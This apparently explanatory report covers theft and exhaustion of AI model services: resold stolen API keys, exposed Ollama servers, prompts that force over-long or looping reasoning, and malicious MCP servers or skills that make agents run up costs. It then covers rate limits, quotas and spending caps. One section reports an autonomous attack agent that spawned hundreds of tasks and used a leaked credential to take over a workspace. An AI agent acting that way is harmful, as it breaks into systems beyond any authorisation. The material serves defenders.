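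The retailer's account might not be able to process so many large requests, since providers usually give small customers low rate limits. The victim in Google's case was probably a large user of AI with high limits. Unit 42 notes that many providers don't cap use, because a cap could interrupt a customer's work, and instead bill for it at the end of a period. A victim who waits for the bill may not learn of the theft for weeks.

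A victim also loses far more money than the thief is likely to earn. At $60 a month, Jet Night would need almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in a million dollars. If the provider charged $2 a call, 30 calls would cost as much as a subscriber's monthly fee. As long as somebody else pays for the calls, a reseller has little reason to discourage wasteful use.

### How representative are these bills?

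Google and Unit 42 both sell protection against this kind of theft, and the cases they publish are severe. Duggan, who read Google's report in full, points out that it does not give the number of incidents or victims, or the total loss. Its figures are examples of what can happen, so the retailer can't use them to estimate how likely it is to lose $100,000 next year, or what a typical victim loses.

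The reports may also overlap. Unit 42 describes cases in which attackers put exposed credentials into a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone stopped them. The largest victim in Google's report lost about the same amount. Neither company names its victims, so both may have investigated the same one, and the two losses should not be added together.

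The published cases probably exaggerate the typical loss and leave out most of the thefts. A company that loses $3,000 is unlikely to hire a security firm like Mandiant and may never tell anyone. Some thefts must also be small enough that the owner mistakes them for normal use. Markovic reports that one group tested its stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts.

The evidence is stronger on how the trade works. Sysdig, Google, Unit 42 and Microsoft worked from different victims' records, or at least from different investigations, and all describe the same arrangement, in which customers pay for access through a shared proxy that uses stolen credentials. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) gives Sysdig's own account of how the trade developed. Sysdig predicted in 2024 that criminals would commercialise the practice, and it reports that marketplaces were doing so by early 2026.

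### An agent that searched for Bedrock credentials

Attackers have begun using AI agents to seek access to other AI models. On 2 December 2026, the AI search company Perplexity disclosed that an autonomous agent had spent about two weeks trying to get cloud credentials from the company's systems. The attacker wanted to use models on Amazon Bedrock, according to *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026).

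The attacker opened a handful of disposable accounts in late October and explored slowly at first. On 2 November, the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Some tried to make Perplexity's own servers fetch information from the part of Amazon's cloud that issues temporary credentials to programs. This was another attempt to create a confused deputy, since Perplexity's servers are allowed to request credentials that an outsider can't. The servers checked the addresses they were asked to visit and refused.

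The agent also tried to guess the names of files that might contain secrets. Amazon logged 3,681 failed attempts over 14 hours, and the agent opened no private file. The attempts failed because each request had to pass a permission check, whoever sent it. Blocking the attacker's accounts one by one would not have worked well, because the attacker used more than 40 email accounts and about 290 intermediate addresses.

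Perplexity learned more about the attack than victims usually do because the attacker had left files on a server that anyone could browse. The agent ran on Cairn, an open-source security-testing system in which a person sets a goal and the software assigns tasks to worker agents. In one campaign, a single worker created 276 further tasks over 19.5 hours, often building new approaches from ones that had failed. A human attacker would probably have given up sooner, and this persistence may matter more to defenders than the agent's skill.

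The files showed that the agent had got into two other companies, which Perplexity notified but did not name. At one, it found a customer's credential in deleted code history. The credential still worked, and the agent used it to take over the customer's workspace as an administrator. According to ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026), the goal in all three attacks was access to two leading models through Bedrock, but the agent never obtained it.

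This account comes from Perplexity, which has an interest in reporting that its defences worked, but the attacker's own files are good evidence about the method. The comparison between the three companies is also useful, because the same agent failed against one that checked every request and succeeded against one where somebody had deleted a credential without cancelling it.

### Model servers without a login

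A company can also run a model itself, using weights the developer has published. The retailer might do this to keep customers' questions on its own machines. Ollama, a popular program for this, downloads a model and answers requests from other programs.

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on and does not require a login, which is reasonable for one person with a laptop. A developer who wants to reach the model from a second machine may change a setting so that Ollama accepts requests from the network. If the machine running Ollama also has a public internet address and no firewall, anyone on the internet can use the model without stealing a key. The owner may never have thought of the machine as a service.

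Researchers look for such machines by contacting large numbers of internet addresses and noting which respond like a model server. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, did this with the scanning company Censys and published the results in January 2026. Over 293 days they found about 175,000 Ollama servers in 130 countries, some in data centres and others on home connections.

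The number of servers available on any one day was much lower. Home internet addresses change, so one machine can be counted several times, and many servers were online only briefly. SentinelLABS found that a steady core of about 23,000 servers accounted for most of the activity. That core matters more to someone who wants to resell access, because customers would not pay for a model that could go offline at any time.

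A 2025 academic scan by Hou and colleagues, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, covered 15 kinds of server software and found 320,102 public services. Its total is higher than the SentinelLABS count mainly because it includes more kinds of software, so comparing the two doesn't show whether exposure is rising or falling. A public service may still require a login. In the study's tests, Ollama servers answered over 35% of requests sent without a login, and some other programs were stricter.

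An exposed model server may have nothing useful to a thief. Cisco's security researchers found just over 1,100 exposed Ollama servers in 2025, and only about a fifth had a model ready to use. Many of the models that people run at home are also small and free to download, so there is little reason to steal access to them.

SentinelLABS reported that nearly half of the servers in its scan advertised support for tools. That label describes what the model can do and does not show that the owner had connected any tools. Connected tools would be a serious problem if strangers could use them to read files or run programs. The scan of MCP servers by Zhou and colleagues is better evidence of how many tools are open to strangers.

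Unlike a stolen key, an open server may not increase its owner's bill when strangers use it. Suppose the retailer runs its own model on a machine like the one in the eight-minute intrusion, rented for $32.77 an hour. The machine costs about $786 a day however much it is used. If strangers take up half its capacity, the retailer's bill stays the same, but its chatbot gets slower. The retailer might then rent a second machine, mistaking the strangers' traffic for customer demand.

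### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Scans count machines that strangers could use. Researchers find out whether strangers try to use such machines by setting up honeypots, which are decoys that imitate open model servers and record all activity. The security company Pillar Security set up honeypots and named the campaign it observed Operation Bizarre Bazaar.

SecurityWeek reports that Pillar recorded more than 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day, which implies about 36 days of recording. Pillar describes three connected parts. Automated programs scan the internet for exposed systems. A second operation, linked to the website silver.inc, tests those systems, including which models are available and how good the answers are. A marketplace controlled by silver.inc then sells access to more than 30 models, advertises on Discord and Telegram, and takes payment through PayPal or in cryptocurrency.

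The tests usually came two to eight hours after a scan. Pillar infers from this delay that silver.inc either watches public scan results or runs its own scanners. Either way, a developer who opens a model to the internet one morning for a demonstration, planning to close it that evening, could find it on a reseller's list by the afternoon.

According to Pillar, silver.inc sells access at 40 to 60% below the normal price. Jet Night charges 40 to 76% less than legitimate subscriptions. Jet Night depends on stolen keys, while silver.inc also uses unsecured servers. Duggan lists exposed Ollama servers among the access routes in Google's report too, so stolen keys and exposed servers probably supply the same market.

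The 35,000 sessions are attempts against decoys, so they don't show how many real servers silver.inc sold, how many customers it had or what any owner lost. A session may be a single automated visit, and a decoy that looks attractive will draw more visits than a typical server. The study is good evidence that open servers attract attention quickly and that someone has built a business around finding them.

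Morin adds that the campaign also targeted MCP servers, which could expose an owner to greater losses than the stolen computing. If the retailer's open server can search its order database, a silver.inc customer who paid for cheap answers might also be able to read the orders. Pillar similarly warns about conversations that contain customer records or source code, but neither describes a victim who lost data this way.

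The retailer can avoid all of this by placing its own model behind the gateway that already protects the rented one. The server running the model should accept connections only from the gateway, and the gateway should require a credential. Someone should then test the setup from outside the company's network, because a server exposed to the internet looks the same from inside the network as one that isn't.

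## Why can a few requests exhaust a model service?

Strangers who use a company's openly accessible model server take capacity away from its customers. Even a few strangers can cause trouble if their requests are long, because one long request can fill as much of a server's memory as a hundred short ones.

### Reading the input and writing the output

*Barter* (2026), a paper on scheduling agents' requests, describes how a server handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole input in parallel. In the second, called decode, it writes the output one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

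Graphics processors do many calculations at once, so they process long inputs quickly. Generating output is slower because the processor has to go through the model's weights again for every token. This is probably one reason Anthropic charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token.

To write a token, the model needs intermediate results, called keys and values, from all the earlier tokens. The server stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them. In most models, the cache grows with every token the model reads or writes, and it stays in memory until the request finishes. As *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* (2026) points out, a long answer therefore needs more memory and holds it for longer.

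### How much memory a request needs

For a standard model, the size of the cache in bytes is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The formula includes a 2 because the server stores both keys and values. Layers are the processing steps that a model applies one after another. Each layer has several key-value heads, each with its own keys and values. The head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains.

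*KV-LTM* (2026) applies the formula to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. The model has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and each number takes 2 bytes. Multiplying 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 gives 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token. A request of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 33 GB.

Suppose a server has 80 GB of memory free after loading the model's weights. It can hold two requests of 100,000 tokens at once, and a third has to wait. The same memory could hold about 240 requests of 1,000 tokens, roughly the length of a question about a late parcel.

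Many newer models need less memory. DeepSeek's recent models store a compressed version of the keys and values. According to *Minima-KV* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B keeps a growing cache in only 16 of its 64 layers. The table applies the formula, or its equivalent for the compressed design, to four models.

| Model | Cache per token | Requests of 100,000 tokens in 80 GB | Requests of 1,000 tokens in 80 GB |
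|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 327,680 bytes | 2 | 244 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 131,072 bytes | 6 | 610 |
| DeepSeek-V3 type | 70,272 bytes | 11 | 1,138 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65,536 bytes | 12 | 1,220 |

The figures for Qwen are slightly too high because its other layers need a fixed amount of memory for each request. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) finds a similar gap between designs: at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3-70B needs 41.9 GB and DeepSeek-V2 needs 8.8 GB. A design that uses less memory lets a server hold more requests of every length, but a long request still takes up as much memory as about a hundred short ones.

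Servers can also save memory by storing only one copy of text that many requests share. This helps with the standing instructions that begin every request to the retailer's chatbot, but not with a research paper that only one visitor has pasted in.

The gap widens further when we count how long each request holds its memory. Suppose a server runs a model with the same cache size as Llama-3.3-70B and writes 50 tokens a second for each request. The parcel question holds about 0.36 GB for the four seconds it takes to write a 200-token answer. The request to rewrite the research paper, with 125,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, holds about 43 GB for 200 seconds. When memory is multiplied by time, the paper request uses about 5,900 times as much as the parcel question, but it costs only 88 times as much at Opus 5.5's prices. The comparison is rough because Anthropic doesn't publish the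 design of Opus 5.5, but it suggests that token counts can greatly understate how much a long request interferes with others.

### When one request delays another

Servers usually process many requests at once, which is called batching. The processor reads the model's weights once and generates the next token for every request in the batch, so it does more useful work in each pass.

If a server takes one request at a time, a short question has to wait until a long answer is finished. *Clairvoyant* (2026) calls this head-of-line blocking and describes it as a continuing problem on small local machines, which lack the memory for large batches. Bigger services use continuous batching, in which the server can change which requests are in the batch after every token, so a new question can join while a long answer is still being generated.

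Continuous batching works well as long as there is enough memory. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) timed 40 short requests alone, then alongside eight requests for 800-token outputs. With the long requests running, the typical short request took 2 to 7% longer, and the slowest took at most 4% longer. Engineers often assume that long requests make the slowest short ones take two to ten times as long.

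That result doesn't rule out serious delays from much longer requests, because the memory was probably never close to full. On Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models tested, eight outputs of 800 tokens need less than 1 GB of cache.

Once the memory is full, the server has to refuse new requests or pause some running ones. It can move a paused request's cache to slower memory, or delete the cache and recalculate it later, but both take time. *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* found that when many long outputs compete for memory, existing systems stall a large fraction of requests for minutes. A service can therefore seem to run normally while long requests accumulate, then slow down abruptly.

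*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) argues that attackers should target the server's memory limit instead of the model. Engineers generally plan for long requests that arrive at random times. An attacker can send many of them at once, so a server that handles ordinary traffic may still run out of memory.

Long inputs cause a different delay, because reading one can hold up answers that the server is already writing. To limit this, many servers split the input into chunks and write a few tokens for other requests between chunks. According to *FlowPrefill* (2026), small chunks waste much of the processor's capacity, and large ones bring the delays back. Some services use separate processors for reading and writing, but *LAPS* (2026) found that short inputs still wait behind long ones on the reading processors. Most of the inputs it examined had fewer than 256 tokens, so a few long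 inputs can delay many people.

### Capacity, quota and money

Requests can use up a quota or a budget as well as computing capacity. If the retailer rents its model, it can reach its quota while the provider still has spare hardware. If the retailer has a large quota and no spending cap, it may lose money without anyone noticing a delay.

| What runs out | Who has to deal with it | What customers notice |
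|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Whoever runs the hardware | Slow answers, then failed requests |
| Shared quota | The account holder | Refused requests until the quota renews |
| Money | The account holder | Nothing, until the account reaches a cap or the owner switches the service off |

When somebody causes the third problem at a victim's expense, security engineers call it denial of wallet. OWASP puts all three problems under "unbounded consumption", the tenth entry in its 2025 list of risks for language model applications. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches that entry to two software weaknesses that engineers catalogued long before chatbots: using resources without a limit and repeating a step too many times.

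An account can reach its limit through many ordinary requests, a few large ones or one agent's repeated requests. Suppose the retailer's provider allows it 500,000 tokens a minute. About 416 parcel questions would use up that quota, and rewriting four research papers would exceed it. A single agent could also use it up by sending its long work history back to the model every few seconds. In each case, the chatbot stops answering.

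An attacker's motive depends partly on who pays. A paying customer who makes Opus 5.5 write 4,096 unnecessary tokens owes Anthropic about 8 cents, which compensates the provider unless the extra work delays other customers. Free services and fixed-price subscriptions don't have this protection, and neither does the retailer's chatbot, because visitors choose the requests and the retailer pays for them.

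### Exhaustion without an attacker

Agents can overspend by accident because most models keep no memory between requests. The agent's software has to resend the instructions, earlier steps and tool results each time it calls the model.

Suppose the retailer's agent begins with 10,000 tokens of instructions and data, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history it resends. After ten steps it has sent 190,000 input tokens, which cost $0.76 on Opus 5.5. If the courier's website is down and the agent keeps trying to look up the same parcel, after 100 steps it has sent 10.9 million tokens. These cost $43.60, or 57 times as much for ten times as many steps. Providers often charge less for repeated text, and some agents shorten their history when it gets long, so the real bill could be lower. But if 50 customers ask about parcels during the outage, the retailer has 50 such agents running.

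Poorly designed or poorly explained pricing can lead customers to overspend, even without theft or a looping agent. In July 2025, the company behind the coding tool Cursor apologised for how it had changed its pricing and offered refunds for unexpected charges. It had replaced a monthly allowance of requests with an allowance in dollars. The company said the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones, so users who still thought in terms of requests had no easy way to predict their bills.

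A popular model service can run out of computing capacity. In March 2025, so many people tried ChatGPT's new image generator that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company's graphics processors were "melting". OpenAI temporarily limited how often people could use the generator.

An overload can also start outside the model. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's services, including ChatGPT, were down or impaired for more than four hours. OpenAI explained that it had installed new monitoring software, which made thousands of machines send demanding requests at once to the system that manages them. That system failed under the load, and OpenAI's services could no longer find each other on the network. The models' processors had not run out of capacity. A company that tests only how many questions its model can answer could miss such a weakness.

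### Making a model write too much

Attackers can also look for inputs that require far more computation than their length suggests. *Sponge Examples*, a 2021 paper by Shumailov and colleagues, was among the first to demonstrate this, with inputs that made neural networks use more energy and take longer to respond. Some of its methods were specific to the translation systems of the time, and later researchers have focused on making chatbots write long answers.

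A language model normally stops when it produces a special end marker. Attack prompts make that marker less likely or lead the model into reasoning that doesn't reach a conclusion. Automated searches find these prompts by trying many candidates and keeping those that produce the longest answers.

In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker could only send prompts and read the answers, as any customer can. They searched for 20-token prompts that would make eight models write long answers, up to a cap of 4,096 tokens. Their method generally produced longer answers than four other methods, including one based on sponge examples, although sponge examples did better on the small model Llama 3.2 when the search budget was very low. They estimate that finding a successful prompt cost about $0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $0.44 for one of OpenAI's models.

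The prompts didn't transfer well between models. Prompts that worked on one Llama model usually produced fewer than 800 tokens on others, though they worked better on models that had been trained on the same set of DeepSeek's answers. An attacker would therefore usually have to repeat the search for each target, and perhaps again after the target is updated.

To measure the effect on other users, Li and colleagues attacked their own servers. One server ran a model with 8 billion weights on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, gaming hardware from 2018. They sent ten prompts a minute and allowed outputs of up to 32,768 tokens. At first, each prompt added about four minutes of work. After 80 prompts, or eight minutes, the memory was full and many requests failed. In the most severe tests, the servers' output fell to about 1% of its normal rate.

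This is a real denial of service, but on a small system. The server with gaming cards also ran Transformers, a general-purpose library that many researchers use for experiments, while large providers use software built for heavy traffic. The researchers sent only a limited number of queries to commercial services and did not try to overload them. Their results for Gemini and OpenAI's model therefore measure only the length of the answers, not delays to other customers.

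In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for comparing such attacks. They also limited the attacker to queries, but assumed that the attacker knows how the model divides text into tokens. Their stronger method trains a small network to write prefixes that lengthen the answer. They ran it 1,000 times on each of four models, with a cap of 16,384 tokens.

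| Model | Average output without the attack | Average output with the attack | Runs that reached the cap with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 2,687 tokens | 11,061 tokens | 46% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,477 tokens | 8,342 tokens | 29% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,671 tokens | 3,113 tokens | Under 1% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 369 tokens | 2,055 tokens | None |

On Phi-3, the average response time rose from 49 to 220 seconds. Results varied widely, however, and some prefixes had little effect. Llama-2-7B and Pythia are also unusual targets because they are base models, which continue a text but have not been trained to give an answer and stop. The one Llama model trained for chat never reached the cap. Manu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test leading models or the limits that providers impose, so their benchmark is more useful for comparing attack methods than for estimating the danger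 to a commercial service.

### Attacks on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers usually charge for those steps as output. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to lengthen these steps by adding a short prefix to a question. The prefix leads the model to begin by expressing doubt and then to keep reconsidering its work.

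The researchers tested one version for attackers with full access to the model's weights and another for attackers who can only send queries. The second version seems to need slightly more than query access, because it scores each prefix by how likely the model is to produce certain words, and not every provider reveals those probabilities. The table shows the results for GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems.

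| Model | Attacker's access | Normal output | Output under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | Full | 424 tokens | 13,346 tokens | 31.5 times |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | Queries | 424 tokens | 7,847 tokens | 18.5 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | Full | 253 tokens | 1,980 tokens | 7.8 times |
| QwQ-32B | Full | 991 tokens | 3,298 tokens | 3.3 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Queries | 240 tokens | 2,860 tokens | 11.9 times |
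| OpenAI o3 | Prefix found on gpt-oss-20b | 363 tokens | 798 tokens | 2.2 times |

The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro are more relevant to a commercial service than the paper's headline result, the large increase on the smallest model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and is available through a public API. On three harder sets of tasks, where it normally writes more, the attack increased its output by 2.6 to 3.2 times. Easy questions give the highest ratios because their normal answers are short.

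The financial effect is modest. At Opus 5.5's price, the extra 2,620 tokens from DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cost about 5 cents, less than if a visitor openly asked the retailer's chatbot for a 10,000-token rewrite. The attack is mainly useful against an application that blocks long inputs and unrelated tasks, because a short maths question with an odd prefix might get through.

Miao and colleagues also imitated a small commercial service on one A800, a data-centre processor. The service received about 20 requests a minute, one in ten of them an attack. The average number of requests in progress rose from 2.2 to 17.4, and the server's output slowed from 79 to 60 tokens a second. The wait for the first token nearly doubled, from 22 to 40 milliseconds, but few people would notice either delay. The attack filled only about 17% of the cache on average. The researchers observed severe congestion when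 attacks made up a larger share of the traffic.

### Making an agent do too much

Many providers cap the length of a single answer, but an agent can call a model dozens of times for one task. An attacker who controls a tool the agent uses can exploit this without sending the model a question.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack in *Beyond Max Tokens*. The attacker runs an MCP server that an agent contacts for a legitimate reason. The server withholds its result and asks the agent to make several more calls, each containing long, useless text. It then returns the correct result, so the user gets a good answer and may not suspect anything.

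In tests of this method on six models with two collections of tasks, output grew more than 65-fold in every case. The largest increase was on Mistral Large, from 87 tokens to 57,255, or 658-fold. Llama-3.3-70B still completed 96% of the tasks in one collection, compared with 98% normally.

Unlike most of these experiments, the study also measured the effect on other work. The researchers ran 25 queries at a time on a data-centre machine with eight H200 processors. Peak use of the key-value cache rose from under 1% to between 35 and 74%, and a harmless task on the same machine ran at about half its normal speed on average. However, all 25 queries were attacks, and attacks would normally make up a much smaller share of the queries to a real service.

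The ratio of 658 is so high partly because the normal output is very short. At Opus 5.5's output price, 57,255 tokens cost about $1.15. The experiment ran in a simulator with one tool per task and fixed replies, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ in real products.

In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) tried a similar method in OpenClaw, a real program for running agents. Their attacker publishes a malicious skill, and the victim installs it. Dong and Lu tested three commercial models and calculated the cost at list prices.

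| Model | Normal cost | Highest cost under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 14.8 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5.4 times |

The increases are much smaller than in the simulator for two reasons. OpenClaw sends the model a long set of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, so a normal request already uses 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens. The models also wrote short programs to generate the useless text instead of writing it all out.

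The shortcut reduced the output but didn't prevent the attack, because the agent still had to reread its growing history at each step. Most of the extra cost came from this input. In its most expensive configuration, Claude ran out of room for the history, shortened it and failed to complete the task, for which the user would still have paid about a dollar. A company that monitors only for long answers would miss most of this cost.

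Dong and Lu compared the attacks with typical requests rather than with the same task, and list prices ignore discounts for repeated text. Their dollar figures are still a better guide for the retailer than the ratio of 658. If the retailer's agent handles 10,000 tasks a day at 19 cents each, it costs $1,900 a day. A malicious skill that raises the cost of every task to $1.01 would add about $8,200 a day, though no single task would look alarmingly expensive.

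### How many requests would it take?

The length of an answer only roughly predicts how much disruption it causes, because the same long request can stop a small server and make no difference to a large provider.

If the retailer runs its own copy of Llama-3.3-70B with 80 GB free for the cache, one person could fill most of it by sending requests of 100,000 tokens each from three browser tabs. The third request would have to wait, and the 14 GB left by the first two would hold only about 44 short questions at once, compared with 244 on an empty server.

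A provider with 1,000 such servers could hold 2,000 of the long requests if it had no other traffic. An attacker would need many accounts to send that many at once, and the provider would probably notice. But providers try to keep expensive hardware busy. If ordinary customers already fill 90% of the memory, each server has only 8 GB free and can't accept even one 100,000-token request without delaying someone. At a busy time, an attacker could therefore affect every server with 1,000 long requests, half the number needed to fill the servers when idle.

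## Which limits prevent exhaustion, and how well do they work?

An attacker can send a thousand long requests in seconds unless the provider limits each account's use. The usual way of setting such a limit comes from computer networking and is decades old.

### How a token bucket works

In the token-bucket algorithm, each account has an imaginary bucket that holds units of allowance. The service removes units when the account sends a request and adds new ones at a steady rate until the bucket is full. Engineers call these units tokens, but they need not correspond to tokens of text. In this example, each unit allows one token of text.

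Suppose the retailer's bucket holds 100,000 units and gains 1,000 a second. The bucket is full when the retailer's analyst sends a request that needs 60,000. The service accepts it immediately, which leaves 40,000 units. A second request of the same size needs 20,000 more than the bucket holds, so it has to wait 20 seconds. The wait in seconds is:

(units the request needs − units in the bucket) ÷ units added per second

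The account can average 60,000 tokens a minute. After a quiet period, it can use up to 160,000 in one minute, which is the 100,000 in a full bucket plus a minute's refill. A request larger than the bucket's capacity can never succeed, so this bucket would always reject a 125,000-token research paper.

A simple rate limit gives each account a fresh allowance at the start of every minute. A caller can use one allowance just before the minute ends and another just after, so the server gets two minutes' work within a few seconds. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket, which refills the allowance continuously. It also says that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second.

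### Why counting requests is not enough

With a limit of 60 requests a minute, a caller could send 60 questions of 500 tokens each (30,000 tokens in total) or 60 documents of 50,000 tokens each (3 million). On Opus 5.5, the input alone would cost 12 cents a minute for the questions and $12 a minute for the documents.

Large providers therefore limit tokens as well. The table shows the lowest and highest standard paid tiers from Anthropic's list and from OpenAI's *Rate limits*. Customers move to higher tiers as they build a payment history, and very large customers can negotiate higher limits.

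| Model and tier | Requests a minute | Tokens a minute | Monthly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus 5.5, Start | 4,000 | 2 million input and 400,000 output | $500 |
| Anthropic Opus 5.5, Scale | 13,000 | 10 million input and 2 million output | $200,000 |
| OpenAI Astra, Build | 5,000 | 1 million | $500 |
| OpenAI Astra, Grow | 15,000 | 40 million | $200,000 |

Amazon sets token quotas for some models but doesn't limit the number of requests. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint* gives Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 as examples.

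A thief can still spend a lot of money within these limits. A thief who uses an account on Anthropic's Start tier to send Opus 5.5 only new text, at the full rate, spends $16 a minute and reaches the account's $500 monthly cap in about 31 minutes. Anthropic limits Fable 5.2 separately, so using both models at once can raise spending to $24 a minute. Spending can rise much faster if requests reuse text that the service has stored from earlier ones, because Anthropic charges for stored text, at a reduced price, but doesn't count it towards the input limit. At 4,000 requests a minute, each reusing 100,000 stored tokens, the customer would pay for 400 million tokens a minute that don't count towards that limit.

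Both providers also restrict sudden increases in traffic. OpenAI advises customers who send more than 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, so a tenfold increase takes about an hour and a half. This makes it harder for one large account to overload the servers, but it could also limit a large shop on the first morning of a sale.

A customer within all its limits may still have to wait. Anthropic describes its limits as maximums, not guaranteed minimums, and OpenAI has a separate error message for overloaded models.

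### Counting an answer before the model writes it

A service must accept or refuse a request before it can know how long the answer will be. Providers handle this differently, and their choice affects how many requests a customer can run at once.

Before answering a request, Amazon Bedrock deducts the input tokens plus the longest answer the caller has allowed, according to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*. When the answer is finished, Bedrock corrects the deduction, counting each output token from Opus 5.5 as ten. For a parcel question with 1,000 input tokens and a 500-token cap on the answer, it deducts 1,500 tokens at the start. If the answer is 200 tokens long, the final deduction is 3,000.

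If the developer doesn't set a cap, AWS uses the model's own maximum, which may be 64,000 tokens. Bedrock would then reserve 65,000 tokens for the same parcel question. With a quota of 1 million tokens a minute, a retailer could start only 15 such questions at once, compared with 666 if the cap were 500, and could end up turning away customers.

Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them, so a high cap on answer length doesn't reduce the number of requests that can start. But many long answers may already be under way before their length is counted. A newer Bedrock endpoint also counts output as it appears, and the model stops in the middle of an answer if the quota runs out, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*.

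### Limits on length, time and simultaneous requests

Capping the length of inputs and answers limits how much each request can cost. With the caps suggested earlier for the retailer's chatbot, a request to Opus 5.5 costs at most 1.8 cents.

Length caps are less reliable at protecting a busy server. Li and colleagues repeated their attack on the server with gaming cards, using several different caps. The server slowed down almost as much with a cap of 1,024 tokens as with no cap, and it still slowed noticeably at 256. It remained stable only at 128 tokens, or about 100 words, which is enough to answer a question about a parcel but too short for most other uses. Faster hardware could probably tolerate longer answers.

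**Time limits** end requests that run too long. On a server that generates 50 tokens a second, a 60-second limit stops an answer at about 3,000 tokens. An overloaded server generates tokens more slowly, so ordinary answers also reach the limit and fail. The application also has to cancel the request on the server, or the model may keep generating the answer after the application has stopped waiting for it.

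Failed requests can then make the overload worse, because software often retries automatically. If an application makes four attempts and the provider's software makes four for each, one question becomes 16 requests. OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests towards the rate limit. It advises developers to wait longer after each failure, add a small random delay so that programs don't all retry at the same time, and limit the total number of attempts.

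**Caps on simultaneous requests** address a weakness of rate limits, which control how many requests start but not how many are still running. The number running is roughly:

requests started per minute × minutes each request takes

Li and colleagues sent ten prompts a minute, and each took about four minutes to answer at first, so about 40 would have been running at once. This estimate fits their measurements, in which delays grew steadily until about the 40th prompt, then a little more slowly as the earliest answers finished. If the server had allowed each user only two requests at a time, the attacker could have started only one prompt every two minutes instead of ten a minute.

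This kind of cap automatically admits fewer requests when each one takes longer, which makes it one of the more useful protections for a small server. However, it can slow down a legitimate program that handles many short documents in parallel. It also doesn't limit the size of each request. Two requests of 100,000 tokens could still fill the retailer's own server, so an input cap is needed too.

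### Separate quotas for each customer

Anthropic sets its limits for a whole organisation, and OpenAI sets them for organisations and projects. Neither limits the retailer's individual visitors, so one visitor could use up the allowance they all share.

OpenAI advises its customers to limit how much each user can use in a day, week or month, and to block or review anyone who exceeds the limit. The retailer would have to do this in its own gateway. For example, *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* explains that AWS has no built-in spending cap for each Bedrock user. It describes one workaround that costs about $3.50 a month and acts after about an hour, and another that costs about $15.50 a month and acts almost immediately.

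A company can also divide its allowance between departments or applications. In Anthropic's example, an organisation allowed 40,000 input tokens a minute limits one workspace to 30,000. This leaves at least 10,000 for the other workspaces, which can also use whatever the first one doesn't. The retailer should put such a limit on its test workspace, so that a developer's mistake can't stop the public chatbot. Anthropic doesn't allow a spending limit on the default workspace.

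### Caps on an agent's steps

An agent makes many requests for one task, each of which may be within the per-request limits. OWASP therefore recommends separate caps on the number of steps an agent takes, the tools it uses and the calls it makes to outside services. The caps should be lower for agents that read untrusted material. When an agent reaches a cap, the system should stop it cleanly, record what happened and alert someone.

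The retailer's agent that kept looking up a parcel on a broken courier website ran for 100 steps and cost $43.60. A cap of 20 steps would have limited it to 580,000 input tokens and $2.32. If 50 customers had set off the same loop, the cap would have reduced the total cost from $2,180 to $116.

A malicious tool can instead make each step very long, so the retailer should cap the total tokens for a task as well as the steps. Agents that hand work to other agents need a shared cap. Otherwise, an agent with a 20-step limit could start ten more agents with 20 steps each. Any cap will also stop some legitimate tasks before they finish, and the retailer pays for the unfinished work.

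### Spending caps and alerts

A spending alert emails the account holder but lets the service keep accepting requests, whereas a hard cap makes the service refuse them. A setting's name doesn't always make clear which it does.

Willison (2024) welcomed a new OpenAI setting that rejected requests after a project reached its monthly cap, because it removed the risk of "accidental bankruptcy" from a popular public demonstration. According to a later post on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage*, the monthly budget had become an alert that didn't block requests. OpenAI's *Spend limits* now describes both alerts and hard caps, and customers must turn on enforcement to get a hard cap.

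Hard spending caps take effect late because providers need time to add up the costs. OpenAI warns that spending can slightly exceed the cap. In *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, Stephen and Babar (2026) say that Google's Gemini caps have a delay of about ten minutes and that customers pay for anything they use in that time.

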